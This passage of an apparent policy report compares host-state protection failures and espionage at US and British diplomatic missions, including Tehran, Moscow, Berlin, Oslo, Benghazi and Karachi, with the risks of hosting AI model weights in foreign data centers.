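The court had also ordered Iran to pay reparation. It never set the amount, because the United States dropped the case as part of the bargain, which also barred the hostages from suing Iran. In 2015 Congress authorized paying them up to $10,000 for each day of captivity, from a fund that draws on penalties for sanctions violations. Iran kept the embassy compound and later turned part of it into an anti-American museum.

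The judgment established that Iran was in the wrong, and it remains the leading authority on a host's duty to protect an embassy, but it could not make Iran give the embassy back.

### Shredded papers, and a planned departure

In the hours before the militants took the vault, embassy staff tried to destroy their secret papers but did not finish. The International Court of Justice found that the militants ransacked the remaining archives, and that both the militants and government-controlled media circulated documents said to come from the archives.

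Staff had destroyed many papers with a shredder that cut pages into long strips, and Iranians pieced some of them back together by hand. The occupiers published these, along with papers they had found whole, in dozens of volumes called *Documents from the U.S. Espionage Den*. The disclosures also harmed Iranians who had dealt with the embassy. Abbas Amir-Entezam, a deputy prime minister under Bazargan, received a life sentence after the students used embassy papers to accuse him of spying. American rules now require secret paper to be shredded into particles no larger than one millimeter by five.

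The court ordered Iran to hand over the archives, but returning them could not have repaired this damage, just as returning stolen model weights would not make them secret again.

By contrast, the United States closed its embassy in Sana'a, Yemen's capital, in February 2015, before anyone stormed it. The Houthis, an armed movement from the country's north, had controlled the city since September 2014. Embassy staff destroyed documents and equipment, the Marines disabled their weapons, and the Americans flew out on a civilian aircraft. Houthi fighters took embassy vehicles left at the airport.

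The American staff got out of Sanaa, and no collection of secrets like the Tehran volumes is known to have followed, but the United States lost the use of the compound. Article 45 still required the host to protect it, though the recognized government no longer controlled the city. In November 2021 the Houthis broke in and detained Yemenis who had worked for the embassy. Local employees usually cannot leave on the evacuation flight, and an operator closing a data center in a hurry would face the same problem with its local technicians.

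The Houthis let the Americans leave Sana'a, so comparing it with Tehran doesn't cleanly test planning against improvisation. But the embassy in Tehran also had warning, from the February attack and the fears about the Shah, and its staff still had more secret paper than they could destroy in three hours. Keeping fewer secrets at an exposed site, whether files or copies of a model, is therefore safer than counting on destroying them quickly.

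### Reciprocity, and why it failed in Tehran

The Vienna Convention has no international police force to enforce it and usually relies on reciprocity, since every host state also has diplomats abroad to worry about. In its 1979 order, the International Court of Justice observed that nations "of all creeds and cultures" had kept such "reciprocal obligations" throughout history. Reciprocity helps explain why even hostile governments post police outside each other's embassies.

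This works only if decision-makers value their own missions abroad more than what they would gain by breaking the rule, and expect the other side to respond in a way that hurts. Neither condition held firmly in Tehran.

Khomeini wanted the United States to return the Shah to Iran and was willing to give up normal relations with Washington over it. The ministers who had promised protection had more to lose from a breach, but they did not control the outcome. Bazargan resigned the day after the seizure, and Khomeini soon forbade officials to meet American envoys. A minister's promise is less reliable when someone more senior can cancel it overnight. A company negotiating security for a data center would need to know who in the host country has that power.

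The United States did not take Iranian diplomats hostage in return, which would have broken the same treaty. It limited the size of Iran's missions in December and did not break off relations completely until the following April. A state that respects the Convention can match a restriction or an expulsion, but it cannot respond to hostage-taking by taking hostages itself.

Iran protected other embassies during the same weeks, but that was little help to the Americans. Reciprocity may still have worked between Iran and those other countries, and Iran's leaders may have made an exception only for the United States. Or perhaps they had nothing to gain from holding British or Soviet hostages. The case of the Iraqi consulate slightly favors the first explanation, because relations with Iraq were bad and the two countries were at war within a year.

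The frozen money probably did more to free the hostages than the threat to diplomatic relations did. Other things also changed before the release: the Shah died in July 1980, Iraq invaded Iran in September, and the United States elected a new president in November. But Iran wanted the assets, and the United States could give them back. A country that hosts American data centers may likewise have investments in the United States or need a supply of chips, and these would give the United States leverage that the host's embassy in Washington does not. Such leverage works best for things a host can return, like people, buildings and chips.

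### Kinshasa and Quito

Later cases have involved the host's own forces. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), Uganda complained that Congolese soldiers had attacked its embassy in Kinshasa and mistreated people there in 1998, during an armed conflict between the two countries. The International Court of Justice held Congo responsible. It confirmed that the Vienna Convention still applied during the conflict, and that Article 22 requires a host to keep out its own soldiers as well as others, such as militias.

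Ecuador's raid on Mexico's embassy in Quito in April 2024 tests the rule that a host state's remedy for abuse of an embassy is to expel diplomats. Ecuador had declared Mexico's ambassador *persona non grata* the day before, but Jorge Glas, the former vice-president sheltering inside, stayed there, so the police went in. According to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice*, Ecuador told the court that Mexico was interfering in its affairs by giving safe haven to a convicted criminal. Mexico replied, in a statement that Publicnow (2024) distributed, that inviolability has no exceptions and that Ecuador should have taken its complaint to the court before the raid. Mexico has a much stronger case under the Tehran reasoning, because even genuine abuse of the embassy would not have justified entry.

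The court has not yet decided the case. AméricaEconomía explains that Ecuador's 2024 assurances are still binding because Ecuador made them publicly to another state. In July 2026, Mexico's foreign secretary, Roberto Velasco, said that the first stage had ended in January and that the evidence stage would begin in August (SDP Noticias, *Roberto Velasco explica por qué México y Ecuador no pueden retomar relaciones*, 2026). The case was still open in early November, when El Imparcial published *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026).

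Ecuador has meanwhile lost diplomatic relations with Mexico by breaking the rule. Its president, Daniel Noboa, said in June 2026 that he would like to restore them and pointed to the many Mexican companies investing in Ecuador (Xinhua, *Ecuadorian president seeks to restore diplomatic ties with Mexico*, 2026). Mexico refuses until Ecuador makes formal amends for the raid. The two governments communicate through Switzerland, according to La República EC's *México y Ecuador se enfrentan en el Mundial* (2026), although Velasco said a week later that there was no channel.

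## Moscow, Berlin and Oslo: secrets lost from guarded buildings

In Tehran and Quito, everyone could see that the host government had let intruders into an embassy or entered it itself. In Moscow, Soviet intelligence took secrets from the US embassy for about eight years without forcing a door, and the Americans did not notice. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention gave the embassy's papers legal protection throughout, but a government cannot protest a theft it doesn't know about. The same problem applies to model weights, because a thief can copy them without the owner noticing.

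### The typewriters

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside. The episode appears in *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history of a later and more elaborate case. The history was written for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

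In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that the United States was probably a target too. They wanted to bring the electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow back to America, where they could take it apart thoroughly and the Soviets could not interfere. President Reagan approved the plan, called GUNMAN, in February 1984, and most embassy staff believed their equipment was being upgraded.

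The embassy had no central inventory, and the machines often did not match their diagrams. About ten tons of new equipment went in and eleven tons of old equipment came out. People carried most of it by hand, because after the first day the Soviets switched off the elevator's power for "preventive maintenance."

On 23 July 1984, a technician at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland saw an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. The technician X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden in a metal bar that ran along its length. Inspectors eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 from the US embassy in Moscow and three from the US consulate in Leningrad.

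A Selectric prints with a ball covered in characters. Each key moves a different combination of small metal arms, which turn and tilt the ball so that the right character hits the paper. Soviet technicians had replaced six of these arms with ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar picked up the magnets' movements, and the circuits converted each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight keystrokes, the bug sent the codes by radio, in a very short burst, to a listening post nearby. Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the characters on the ball, so the listeners probably had to work out some of the text from which letters were most likely. The bug could not detect spaces or hyphens.

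The first bugged typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976. The Americans missed it and its successors partly because the bugs were very well designed. They transmitted in the same frequency band as Soviet television, in bursts too brief for the inspectors' equipment to detect, much of which dated from the 1950s. Their operators could also turn them off when inspectors visited.

But the Americans also overlooked clues. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney and never worked out what it was for. That year a technician also checked typewriters for bugs but X-rayed only the electrical parts, assuming that any bug would draw power from them, when the bugs then in use ran on batteries. Many security staff expected an attack on the code machines, but people typed secrets on the typewriters before anyone encoded them. The Soviets seem to have understood this risk, since they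 barred their own staff from typing classified papers on electric machines.

Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The FBI tried to find out who had used the bugged machines, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. Maneki reports no sign that any American helped. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters on their way to the embassy, which would have taken a skilled technician about half an hour.

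The NSA took apart and X-rayed every replacement item before shipping, so that inspectors would have a record to compare it with later. Staff sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce and sent it as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. The staples in the wrapping also had microscopic marks. As far as the agency knows, nobody tampered with the shipment. In 1988 the State Department built a permanent facility to inspect and pack all equipment that would handle unencrypted text at posts abroad.

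### A new building full of microphones

The United States began building new offices for the Moscow embassy in 1979. Soviet workers cast much of the concrete structure away from the site, without American supervision. By 1985 the Americans had found so many listening devices in the structure that they stopped construction. Officials and members of Congress argued for years about whether to demolish the building. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the US ambassador plans of the devices, but the Americans could not be sure the plans were complete.

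The United States eventually removed the top two floors and used American crews and materials to build four secure ones in their place. The lower floors could still be used for unclassified work. Staff moved into the building in 2000, about 15 years after construction had stopped.

The United States now treats the construction of an embassy as part of its security. A 1986 law generally reserves large embassy projects, and those with sensitive security features, for American bidders. Local workers may build ordinary offices, but Americans with security clearances do the sensitive work in the secure rooms. Cleared American guards control who enters the site, and trained technicians watch for tampering.

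Materials for the secure rooms need similar care. Some come from the United States under guard and stay in locked storage until the builders need them. A cleared American can also choose items from a local supplier's stock without notice, so nobody can know in advance which ones to bug. Inspectors can check a steel stud fairly easily, but a sealed electrical unit is much harder to check, so how it reaches the site matters more.

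### A Marine with a top-secret clearance

After losing the typewriter bugs in 1984, Soviet intelligence recruited one of the Moscow embassy's guards, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, who spied for it in 1985 and 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lonetree Makes Deal for Cut in Sentence*. As a Marine Security Guard, Lonetree had access to areas that local guards could not enter. He fell in love with Violetta Seina, a Soviet translator at the embassy, and she introduced him to "Uncle Sasha", who turned out to be a Soviet agent.

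Lonetree gave the Soviets floor plans of the Moscow embassy and the names of CIA officers. After he moved to the embassy in Vienna in 1986, he passed on its blueprints and some burn bags, which hold secret papers awaiting destruction. According to *Caught in a Honeypot Marine Clayton Lonetree Betrays His Country* (2014), from ADST's oral-history archive of American diplomacy, the bags contained top-secret cables, some about arms reductions.

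He was discovered because he approached the CIA's station chief in Vienna on 14 December 1986 and confessed, not because a camera or search exposed him. The Marine Corps first charged him with letting Soviet agents into the Moscow embassy, but a general dropped that accusation and others before the trial, as Moore (1987) reported in *Marine Ex-Guard at Embassy To Be Tried for Espionage*. A court-martial convicted him in August 1987 of espionage and 12 other charges.

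His defense argued that he had given the KGB unimportant secrets as a self-appointed double agent. The court-martial sentenced him to 30 years in prison, which the Marine Corps reduced to 25 when he agreed to tell investigators everything. A military appeals court later upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, and the judge there cut the term to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lonetree, Embassy Guard Convicted of Espionage, Has Term Cut to 20 Years*. The term was later cut again to 15 years, according to the Deseret News' *Marine to leave prison but he won't shed legacy*, and he left prison in February 1996 after about nine years.

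The burn bags show that secrets need protection until someone has destroyed them. The nearest equivalent at a data center is a failed disk that has not yet been shredded.

### A night guard in Berlin

David Smith, a British citizen, worked as a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin from 2016 until his arrest in 2021. His post was junior, but it let him walk through restricted offices at night when nobody else was there. In *R -v- David Smith Sentencing Remarks* (Wall, 2023), the judge describes how Smith used that access.

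From 2018 Smith photographed papers on desks and in private drawers, including some marked secret. One was a sensitive report from cabinet ministers to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. He stored staff members' personal details in a computer file whose name suggested holiday photographs. In 2020 he also filmed the offices, including the door nameplates and often the view from the windows, which would help someone locate each room.

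That May he wrote anonymously to a military attaché at the Russian embassy, enclosing a booklet of staff names and contact details. In November he wrote to another attaché and enclosed photographs of colleagues, which he had labeled with personal information. The judge was sure that Smith also had regular contact with someone at the Russian embassy and took money for his material, though nobody could establish how much contact he had or how much money he took.

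Colleagues had heard Smith criticize Britain and thought he sympathized with President Putin. But investigators identified him by tracing the second letter, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In August 2021 the British set a trap in which a man calling himself Dmitry visited the embassy, posing as a Russian with secrets to offer. Smith kept an extra copy of Dmitry's document and the packaging of a SIM card that the embassy had given him. He then filmed the embassy's security footage of the visit while a hidden camera recorded him (Dunton 2023, *British embassy staffer who spied for Russia gets 13 years in jail*). German police arrested him.

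Smith pleaded guilty to eight offenses and was sentenced to 13 years and two months. The embassy had to warn its staff and overhaul its procedures, which had cost £820,000 by the time he was sentenced. Wall assessed the harm as high but not the highest, because Smith had not revealed top-level military secrets.

The British had suspected Smith since late 2020 or early 2021 but kept him in his job. The court did not learn why, though watching a suspect can produce evidence and expose contacts. Waiting would be riskier for an AI company if the suspect could reach the weights, because the company could lose the whole model through one successful copy.

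### A guard in Oslo

The guard at the US embassy in Oslo was a Norwegian in his twenties whose name the courts have not made public. He had worked there for about two years when Norway's domestic intelligence agency arrested him in November 2024. He had no security clearance, though he told his foreign contacts that he did. His lawyers compared his access to a janitor's (Blackburn 2025, *Former guard at US embassy in Norway convicted of spying*).

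The Oslo guard contacted the Russian and Iranian embassies himself in the spring of 2024. During his trial, Norway's News in English reported in *Alleged spy at US Embassy faces Norway's longest jail term* that he exchanged 42 emails with a Russian officer and supplied photographs of the US embassy's communications equipment. He also passed on floor plans, security routines, and the addresses and license plates of staff and their families. In October 2025 the court found that Russia had paid him €10,000 and Iran 0.17 bitcoin, according to The National's *Former guard at US embassy in Norway spied for Iran and Russia* (2025).

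ABC News' *A Norwegian student has been arrested on charges of spying* describes messages that police found between the student and an apparent handler, but does not explain what first made the police suspicious.

The man admitted sharing the information but denied that it was secret or harmful. The court convicted him on five espionage-related charges and sentenced him to three years and seven months, a little over half of what prosecutors had asked for. It held that someone could use the information to attack the people concerned. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and took one month off the sentence. His lawyer said the appeals judges believed he had never held or spread confidential material, but considered it a crime to gather such information in order to pass it on. The lawyer expected to take the case to Norway's Supreme Court, according to Norway's News in English's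 *US Embassy security guard loses his appeal of espionage charges* (2026).

His motives would be hard to screen for. He said he was provoked by American support for Israel in the Gaza war, and especially by an exercise in which Norwegian special forces practiced defending US diplomats from Palestinian activists. His lawyer said he mainly wanted money. A guard at an American data center could also pass every check when hired and later come to hate the employer's government.

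The trial risked exposing sensitive information, so the United States asked for a court-appointed lawyer with some of the rights of a victim's counsel to help prevent leaks. Norwegian prosecutors did not object and a lower appeals court agreed, but a committee of Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett) refused in *HR-2025-1445-U* (2025), holding that the United States could protect the information in other ways. A company whose technician stole secrets abroad would also depend on local prosecutors and judges, and might have to reveal more about its security than it wanted.

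### Local builders, local technicians

Hiring only guards from home would have ruled out the Norwegian in Oslo but would not have prevented the other two cases, since Lonetree was American and Smith was British. No one caught either man taking secrets before he came under suspicion. Lonetree confessed, and Smith wrote a letter that investigators could trace. A thief who needs no buyer, or who works for a foreign service from the start, might neither confess nor write such a letter.

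An AI data center built by local contractors and run by local technicians has some of the same weaknesses as these embassies. Customs officers may hold its servers. Builders know where the cables and power lines run, and guards can copy floor plans that help someone plan a theft or an attack.

The comparison with Moscow is weaker for the building itself. The new embassy's walls were valuable to the KGB because people would discuss secrets inside the building all day. Few people do that in a server hall, so altered equipment is a greater danger there than a microphone in the concrete.

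Model weights are also much larger than a diplomatic cable. At five keystrokes a second, a GUNMAN typewriter bug would have had 20 bits a second to transmit. Sending one terabyte at that rate would take more than 12,000 years. Modern devices are vastly faster, but sending out a whole model by hidden radio would still be conspicuous. File size is less protection against a technician, who could carry several terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive. It does not protect an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long and would have taken the GUNMAN bug about 13 seconds to send.

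In other ways a data center is harder to protect than an embassy. A private company cannot send its servers as diplomatic cargo, so the host's customs officers may open them. The company also has far more equipment to inspect. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system weighs about 3,000 pounds, so the ten tons of equipment the NSA carefully prepared for Moscow weighed about as much as seven racks, and a large site has thousands. An operator could inspect a sample, or concentrate on the machines that hold weights and keys, but would have to accept more risk with the rest.

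In 2018 the US Secret Service responded to press reports about a Russian employee it had dismissed from its Moscow office. *US Secret Service Response Guardian Reporting* (2018) rejected talk of a breach and said that local staff worked only on projects whose information the agency intended to share with the Russian government. That is the agency's own defense, but the principle is sound, because local employees cannot leak secrets that never reach them. Technicians are harder to keep away from secrets than most local embassy staff, but a data center could apply the principle by having cleared staff wipe or remove a broken server's storage before a local technician repairs the machine. This would be slower and more expensive than letting the nearest technician open the rack.

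## Benghazi, 2012: a host too weak to protect

Armed men attacked the US mission in Benghazi, Libya, on the night of 11 September 2012. Four Americans died, including the ambassador, Christopher Stevens. Unlike Iran's government in Tehran, the Libyan government did not side with the attackers, but it had almost no force of its own in the city to send.

US law requires the Secretary of State to convene a review board after an attack like this. The Accountability Review Board for Benghazi interviewed more than 100 people and reported in December 2012. The times in its report are estimates.

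The 2011 uprising against Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, began in Benghazi. Stevens arrived there that April as the American envoy to the rebels. He became ambassador in Tripoli, the capital, in May 2012, and returned to Benghazi on 10 September, partly to fill a gap between temporary heads of the mission. By then local militias ran the city.

### The compound and its guards

The mission covered about eight acres behind a wall. Stevens stayed in the main residence, Villa C, which had a "safe area" behind a steel gate. An alley led to Villa B and to an office where an agent could watch the security camera feeds.

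Seven Americans were in the compound that night: Stevens, the communications officer Sean Smith and five Diplomatic Security agents, two of whom had come from Tripoli to protect the ambassador. For everything else they relied on Libyans:

- The mission had asked for a marked police car outside the gate at all hours, but one came only now and then.
- A contractor, Blue Mountain Libya, supplied five unarmed guards per shift to work the gates, patrol and give warning.
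- Four armed members of the February 17 Martyrs' Brigade, a coalition of militias, normally lived on the compound, though one was away. The United States also paid the brigade to act as a quick reaction force, and its barracks were less than two kilometers away.

The CIA had a separate base in the city, known as the Annex, with its own security team.

### From breach to evacuation

A police car that had been at the main gate for 40 minutes drove away at 9:42 p.m. At about the same time, dozens of attackers, many of them armed, came through the gate. The board could not establish how they got in so quickly, but thought the unarmed guards might have left the pedestrian gate open when they fled. The agent watching the cameras sounded the alarm and called the Annex and the embassy in Tripoli.

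The agents carried pistols, but their rifles and body armor were in their rooms. One agent took Stevens and Smith into the safe area. The rest ran to the other buildings for their equipment, and attackers in the alley then cut them off from Villa C.

The attackers first burned the militia's quarters, apparently with fuel from cans stored next to uninstalled generators. At Villa C they banged on the gate of the safe area, did not get through, and left after setting fires elsewhere in the house. Smoke soon filled the safe area. The agent inside opened a bathroom window, which drew in more smoke, then crawled to a bedroom and climbed out of its window, shouting to the others to follow, but they did not. The agent went back in several times under fire but could not find them.

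The Annex team left for the compound at about 10:05 p.m., 23 minutes after the breach. Its leaders had been trying to get help from local forces, and on the way the team stopped and asked without success for militiamen to join. A few February 17 members reached Villa C nearly an hour after the attack began. The rescuers found Smith dead but could not find Stevens. The agents came under attack again and drove to the Annex in an armored car, which gunmen hit on the way. Libyan civilians later found Stevens in the villa and took him to a hospital, where doctors tried for 45 minutes to revive him. Both men apparently died from the smoke.

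The steel gate kept the attackers out, but the compound had no breathing equipment, and in less than half an hour smoke from the fire overcame the people sheltering behind the gate. A locked server hall could have the same weakness, since smoke and heat can ruin electronics behind a door that intruders cannot open.

Attackers fired on the Annex for about an hour around midnight. A seven-person team from Tripoli chartered a plane and reached the Annex at about 5 a.m. Less than 15 minutes later, five mortar rounds landed there in under 90 seconds and killed two security officers, Tyrone Woods and Glen Doherty. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the CIA's base chief then decided the Americans could no longer defend the Annex. A militia with ties to the government helped them evacuate to the airport, and a Libyan air force plane took the last of them to Tripoli.

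### A site without a proper status

The State Department never made the Benghazi mission a consulate or formally notified the Libyan government of it. In December 2011 an under secretary extended the mission for one year. The department treated the compound as a temporary residence, although people also worked there full time.

Because of this classification, the compound was exempt from the security standards for offices, including those in the 1999 law on new embassy buildings, and the bureau that builds embassies would not pay for improvements. Diplomatic Security found other money for a higher wall, the steel gate and window grilles with exits, which helped save the agent in Villa C. But technicians had not yet visited to install the new cameras or repair the broken monitor in the guards' booth. A company could make the same mistake with a leased or trial site abroad if its security rules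 covered only permanent data centers.

The missing notification also weakened any claim that the compound was entitled to an embassy's protection. Under the Vienna Convention, a sending state needs the host's express consent to open mission offices outside the city where its embassy stands, and the treaty on consulates also requires consent. Libya could have argued that it had no special duty to protect a compound it had never accepted.

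Libya is not known to have made that argument, which would have been awkward because Libyan police knew about the compound and sometimes guarded it. The United Arab Emirates treated the site as protected and called on Libya to honor Articles 22 and 29 of the Convention, according to Gulf News' *UAE condemns attack on US consulate*. Opinio Juris also assumed that the treaties applied, but it published the day after the attack, before the board had described the site's irregular status.

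Libya's duty to protect Stevens was clearer because it did not depend on the status of the building. Article 29, which the Congressional Research Service cites in this context, obliges the host to take all appropriate steps to prevent an attack on a diplomat's "person, freedom or dignity". Servers have no such personal protection, so a company with an unregistered site would have weaker legal grounds for demanding that the host protect it.

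### The duty and the means

The board found the Libyan government's response "profoundly lacking", because the government was weak and had almost no influence in Benghazi. The national police there were ineffective, and militias did most of what a government's security forces would do. Libya had a duty to protect Stevens, and probably the compound, but lacked the capacity.

Libya's weakness may have given it a defense that Iran lacked. In the Tehran case, the International Court of Justice found that Iran had the means to act, whereas Libyan officials helped with the flights and the evacuation but could not quickly send a reliable force. The police car's departure is harder to excuse, because a Libyan security official told the local press that he had ordered it away "to prevent civilian casualties".

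A host is also responsible for an attack if it directs the attackers or, under one legal test, has "effective control" of them, as Opinio Juris explains. When the board reported, nobody had publicly established who the attackers were, but Libya's government had so little control over Benghazi's militias that it is unlikely to have directed them.

Dahham (2018), in *The International Responsibility of Host States to Protect Diplomats During Internal Conflicts*, argues that holding the host responsible works in most countries but fails where the government struggles to control its territory, as in Libya. Dahham proposes conducting diplomacy online when an attack seems imminent. An AI company could do something similar more easily than a diplomat, by keeping the weights in a safer country and serving customers over the network, if those customers can accept slower responses. A stronger contract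 with the host would not help much, because the host would still lack the police to carry it out.

### Hiring a militia

The February 17 brigade stood in for those police. It had responded well enough when bombs hit the compound in April and June 2012, but those were much smaller attacks. In the weeks before Stevens arrived, the brigade's members complained about their pay and lack of a contract, and by September they had stopped escorting the mission's vehicles in protest.

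The board called reliance on the brigade "misplaced". It found little evidence that the guards on the compound had warned the Americans, defended the site or summoned help quickly. The brigade was loosely affiliated with the Libyan government but not under its control, unlike the police units the United States later trained under SPEAR. It was made up of many groups with different beliefs, some extremist, and American officials did not understand them well. Fighters also moved between militias, so vetting the brigade would have been difficult even with better information.

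A company might still be tempted to hire the strongest armed group near its data center. The group might deter thieves, but the company would not learn whether the group would fight a larger force until one attacked.

### Warnings and blame

The board listed 20 security incidents in Libya between March and August 2012, including a June bomb that blew a large hole in the compound's wall. Britain closed its Benghazi mission that month, a day after attackers fired a rocket-propelled grenade at its ambassador's convoy. The Red Cross withdrew its representatives from the city in August. The Americans received no specific warning of the September attack, and the board thought officials had relied too much on such warnings. It also believed that people had grown so used to the violence that they would reconsider staying only after an incident worse than the last.

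Staff in Benghazi had also repeatedly asked for more agents. From January to early September, the post had the five agents they requested for only 23 days, not counting military personnel on loan from Tripoli. American staff often stayed for 40 days or less, and many of the agents had little or no experience overseas.

The board blamed the inadequate security on failures at senior levels of two State Department bureaus but did not find that any individual had breached a duty. It also concluded that armed US forces could not have arrived in time to make a difference.

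Congressional committees later published eight reports, according to the A-Mark Foundation's *Benghazi Attack Investigations* (2022). Much of the political argument was about how high the blame should go. In September 2013, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee released an interim report, summarized on the committee's web page *Benghazi Attacks* (2013), that criticized the board for blaming mid-level officials without examining the role of more senior ones in security decisions. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had chosen four of the board's five members, which gave reason to question its independence.

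The House created a special committee on the attack in May 2014. Its Republican majority found that there had been intelligence before the attack that neither American site was safe, and it criticized top officials, including Clinton (Raddatz, Fishel and Siegel, 2016, *Benghazi Committee Releases Final Report*). IBTimes UK's *Controversial congressional committee on Benghazi attack quietly shuts down after final report* gives both sides' views of the result. The chairman described the committee's work as the "final, definitive accounting", but Democrats said its main purpose was to discredit Clinton, who was running for president.

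In the *Report of the Benghazi Select Committee Democratic Members*, the minority complained that Republicans had written the final report in secret, without Democratic input, and had abandoned two hearings on improving security. Both sides may have been partly right, since senior officials could have neglected the mission even if their critics were thinking about an election. Neither complaint gives much reason to doubt that Libya was unable to protect the compound.

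### What changed afterward

The board's first recommendation was that dangerous posts should depend less on the host. The State Department accepted all 29 recommendations, some of them classified. By June 2017 it reported having addressed 26, according to *Diplomatic Security* (2017), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Teams from the State and Defense Departments also inspected 19 dangerous posts, and the State Department said it had addressed 268 of their 287 recommendations. It set up an office for high-threat posts and required several bureaus to plan together before opening such a post.

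A new agreement between the State Department and the Marine Corps gave more priority to protecting people, and the Corps enlarged its embassy detachments. The department first proposed 50 new detachments, but limited funding cut the number to 35 and then to 25, according to Claims Journal's *Modest Improvements in Upping Embassy Safety*. When the inspector general objected that most were going to safer posts, the State Department and the Marine Corps replied that many dangerous posts had no suitable housing, and that Marines were more useful at a safer embassy than waiting at a base in the United States. In 2017 officials still had trouble finding enough Marines.

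GAO found other gaps that year:

- The department had no security guidelines for temporary facilities, although the board had asked for minimum standards and the department was using such buildings in Kabul.
- From 2013 to 2016, posts reported completing 52% of their required emergency drills on average. Posts with a high or critical threat of terrorism or political violence completed only 44%.
- Posts carried out 31 evacuations in those years, and none sent Washington the required report on lessons learned.

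One expert panel proposed that the department waive security standards only after taking every available measure to reduce the risk. The department also rejected this proposal, arguing that urgent cases might need an exception sooner. That is reasonable for an embassy in a crisis, but such exceptions had left the Benghazi compound poorly protected.

### Was Benghazi an exception?

The United States had about 285 diplomatic posts in 2012, and almost none of them suffered a comparable attack that year. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 521 attacks on US embassies, consulates and diplomatic staff between 1970 and 2012, or about 12 a year. At that rate, if each attack hit a single post, the average post would be attacked less than once every 20 years. Stevens was the first US ambassador since 1979 to die by violence.

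Host protection failed elsewhere too. In the same month as the Benghazi attack, protesters broke into the US embassy compounds in Egypt, Yemen, Sudan and Tunisia. In PBS's *Securing Embassies*, an interviewee says the Americans had already learned not to rely on the host after heavy losses in Kuwait, Beirut and Islamabad.

Benghazi was unusual mainly because it combined a nearly absent government with a substandard building and too few security agents. Most diplomatic posts are in countries with working police forces, so an average across all posts understates the danger at the few that share Benghazi's conditions. Those conditions also make Benghazi weak evidence about data centers in well-policed countries. Diplomats sometimes have to work where the government is weak, but a company can usually put its model weights somewhere else.

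The company would still have to watch for a host that weakens after the data center opens. Libya's July 2012 election went better than expected and renewed optimism in Washington, two months before the attack. The board wanted posts to treat "tripwires", danger signs chosen in advance, as triggers for serious decisions about risk. For a data center, one tripwire might be other foreign organizations leaving the city, and the response might be to remove the weights before anyone attacks the site.

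## US missions in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Before a ceasefire took effect on 7 April, a crowd broke into the US consulate in Karachi, Iraqi militias repeatedly fired on the US embassy in Baghdad, and Iranian drones hit the US embassies in Riyadh and Kuwait City. None of the four host governments openly sided with the attackers, whereas Iran's did in 1979. All four also had working security forces, which Libya's government lacked in Benghazi.

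### Karachi: a crowd gets through the gates

On 1 March, the day after Khamenei's death, about 3,000 people gathered in central Karachi to protest. Around 300 of them left for the US consulate on motorbikes, without their leaders' approval. Police officers gave this account to an inquiry set up by the provincial government of Sindh, according to Dawn's *US marine ‘opened fire in retaliation’ when people stormed consulate in Karachi* (2026). The officers had reason to defend their conduct, but they also admitted failures.

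The consulate had 37 policemen assigned to it and about 450 private guards working in three shifts, or perhaps 150 at a time. The police conceded that they had not acted effectively against the people who broke through at two of the gates. Once the crowd was inside, officers from a police unit that protects foreign missions fired 30 shots, all into the air. Protesters grabbed two police weapons and escaped with them. Some of the crowd had brought their own guns, and the inquiry received video of armed men firing inside the consulate grounds. Reporters have published almost nothing about what the private guards did.

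The protesters smashed windows and burned a nearby police post before security forces regained control, according to the Associated Press' *At least 22 people killed and more than 120 injured in Pakistan* (2026). A senior police official said the same day that the crowd had only briefly attacked the perimeter, but later testimony contradicts this.

US Marines also fired. A police officer told the inquiry that "one US marine" shot back after armed protesters opened fire. Dawn's *US Marines fired on protesters storming consulate in Karachi, US officials say* (2026) reported that two US officials had already confirmed to Reuters that Marines fired. In Task & Purpose's *Marines opened fire after group attempted to storm US consulate in Pakistan* (2026), another official called the shooting justified self-defense. Ryan Fitting, a former Marine Security Guard, told the outlet that Marines may use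 lethal force against someone with the means, intent and opportunity to cause harm.

Between 10 and 12 people died, depending on the report. Dawn counted another 49 with bullet wounds, seven of them policemen. Nobody has publicly established who killed the victims:

- The US officials did not know whether the Marines' shots had hit anyone, or whether private guards and police had fired too.
- The police testimony about firing into the air covers only the officers at the consulate. Paramilitary Rangers were also among the forces whose role the inquiry had to examine, and a video from a nearby bridge shows an officer firing directly.
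- Armed protesters may have hit policemen or other protesters.

A provincial minister promised that the inquiry would show "whose bullets hit whom", although its written terms did not include assigning responsibility for the deaths. By 23 March, the inquiry had reached no conclusions and the authorities had only suspended or removed a few police officers, according to The News' *Firing at US consulate* (2026). No later findings are publicly known.

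Pakistan could probably have kept the crowd away. Police had stopped every earlier march before it reached the consulate, according to The News. On the day of the Karachi attack, they used tear gas and batons to hold back crowds heading for the US embassy in Islamabad and the consulate in Peshawar. Within a week they had 1,088 officers guarding the Karachi consulate, up from 37 at the time of the attack. The separate treaty on consulates also requires a host to take "all appropriate steps" to protect them, and it would be hard to argue that 37 officers were enough on the day after Khamenei's death.

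But this looks like a police failure, not a decision to let the Americans be attacked. The Sindh government expressed "deep sorrow and regret" that protesters had entered the consulate, according to APP's *Sindh govt forms high-level JIT for impartial review*. A company running a data center in the same city could have hired as many guards and asked for as many police, but it would have had no Marines to back them up. If its guards had fired on the crowd, the company might have faced a murder investigation in the host country's courts.

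### Baghdad: militias inside the state

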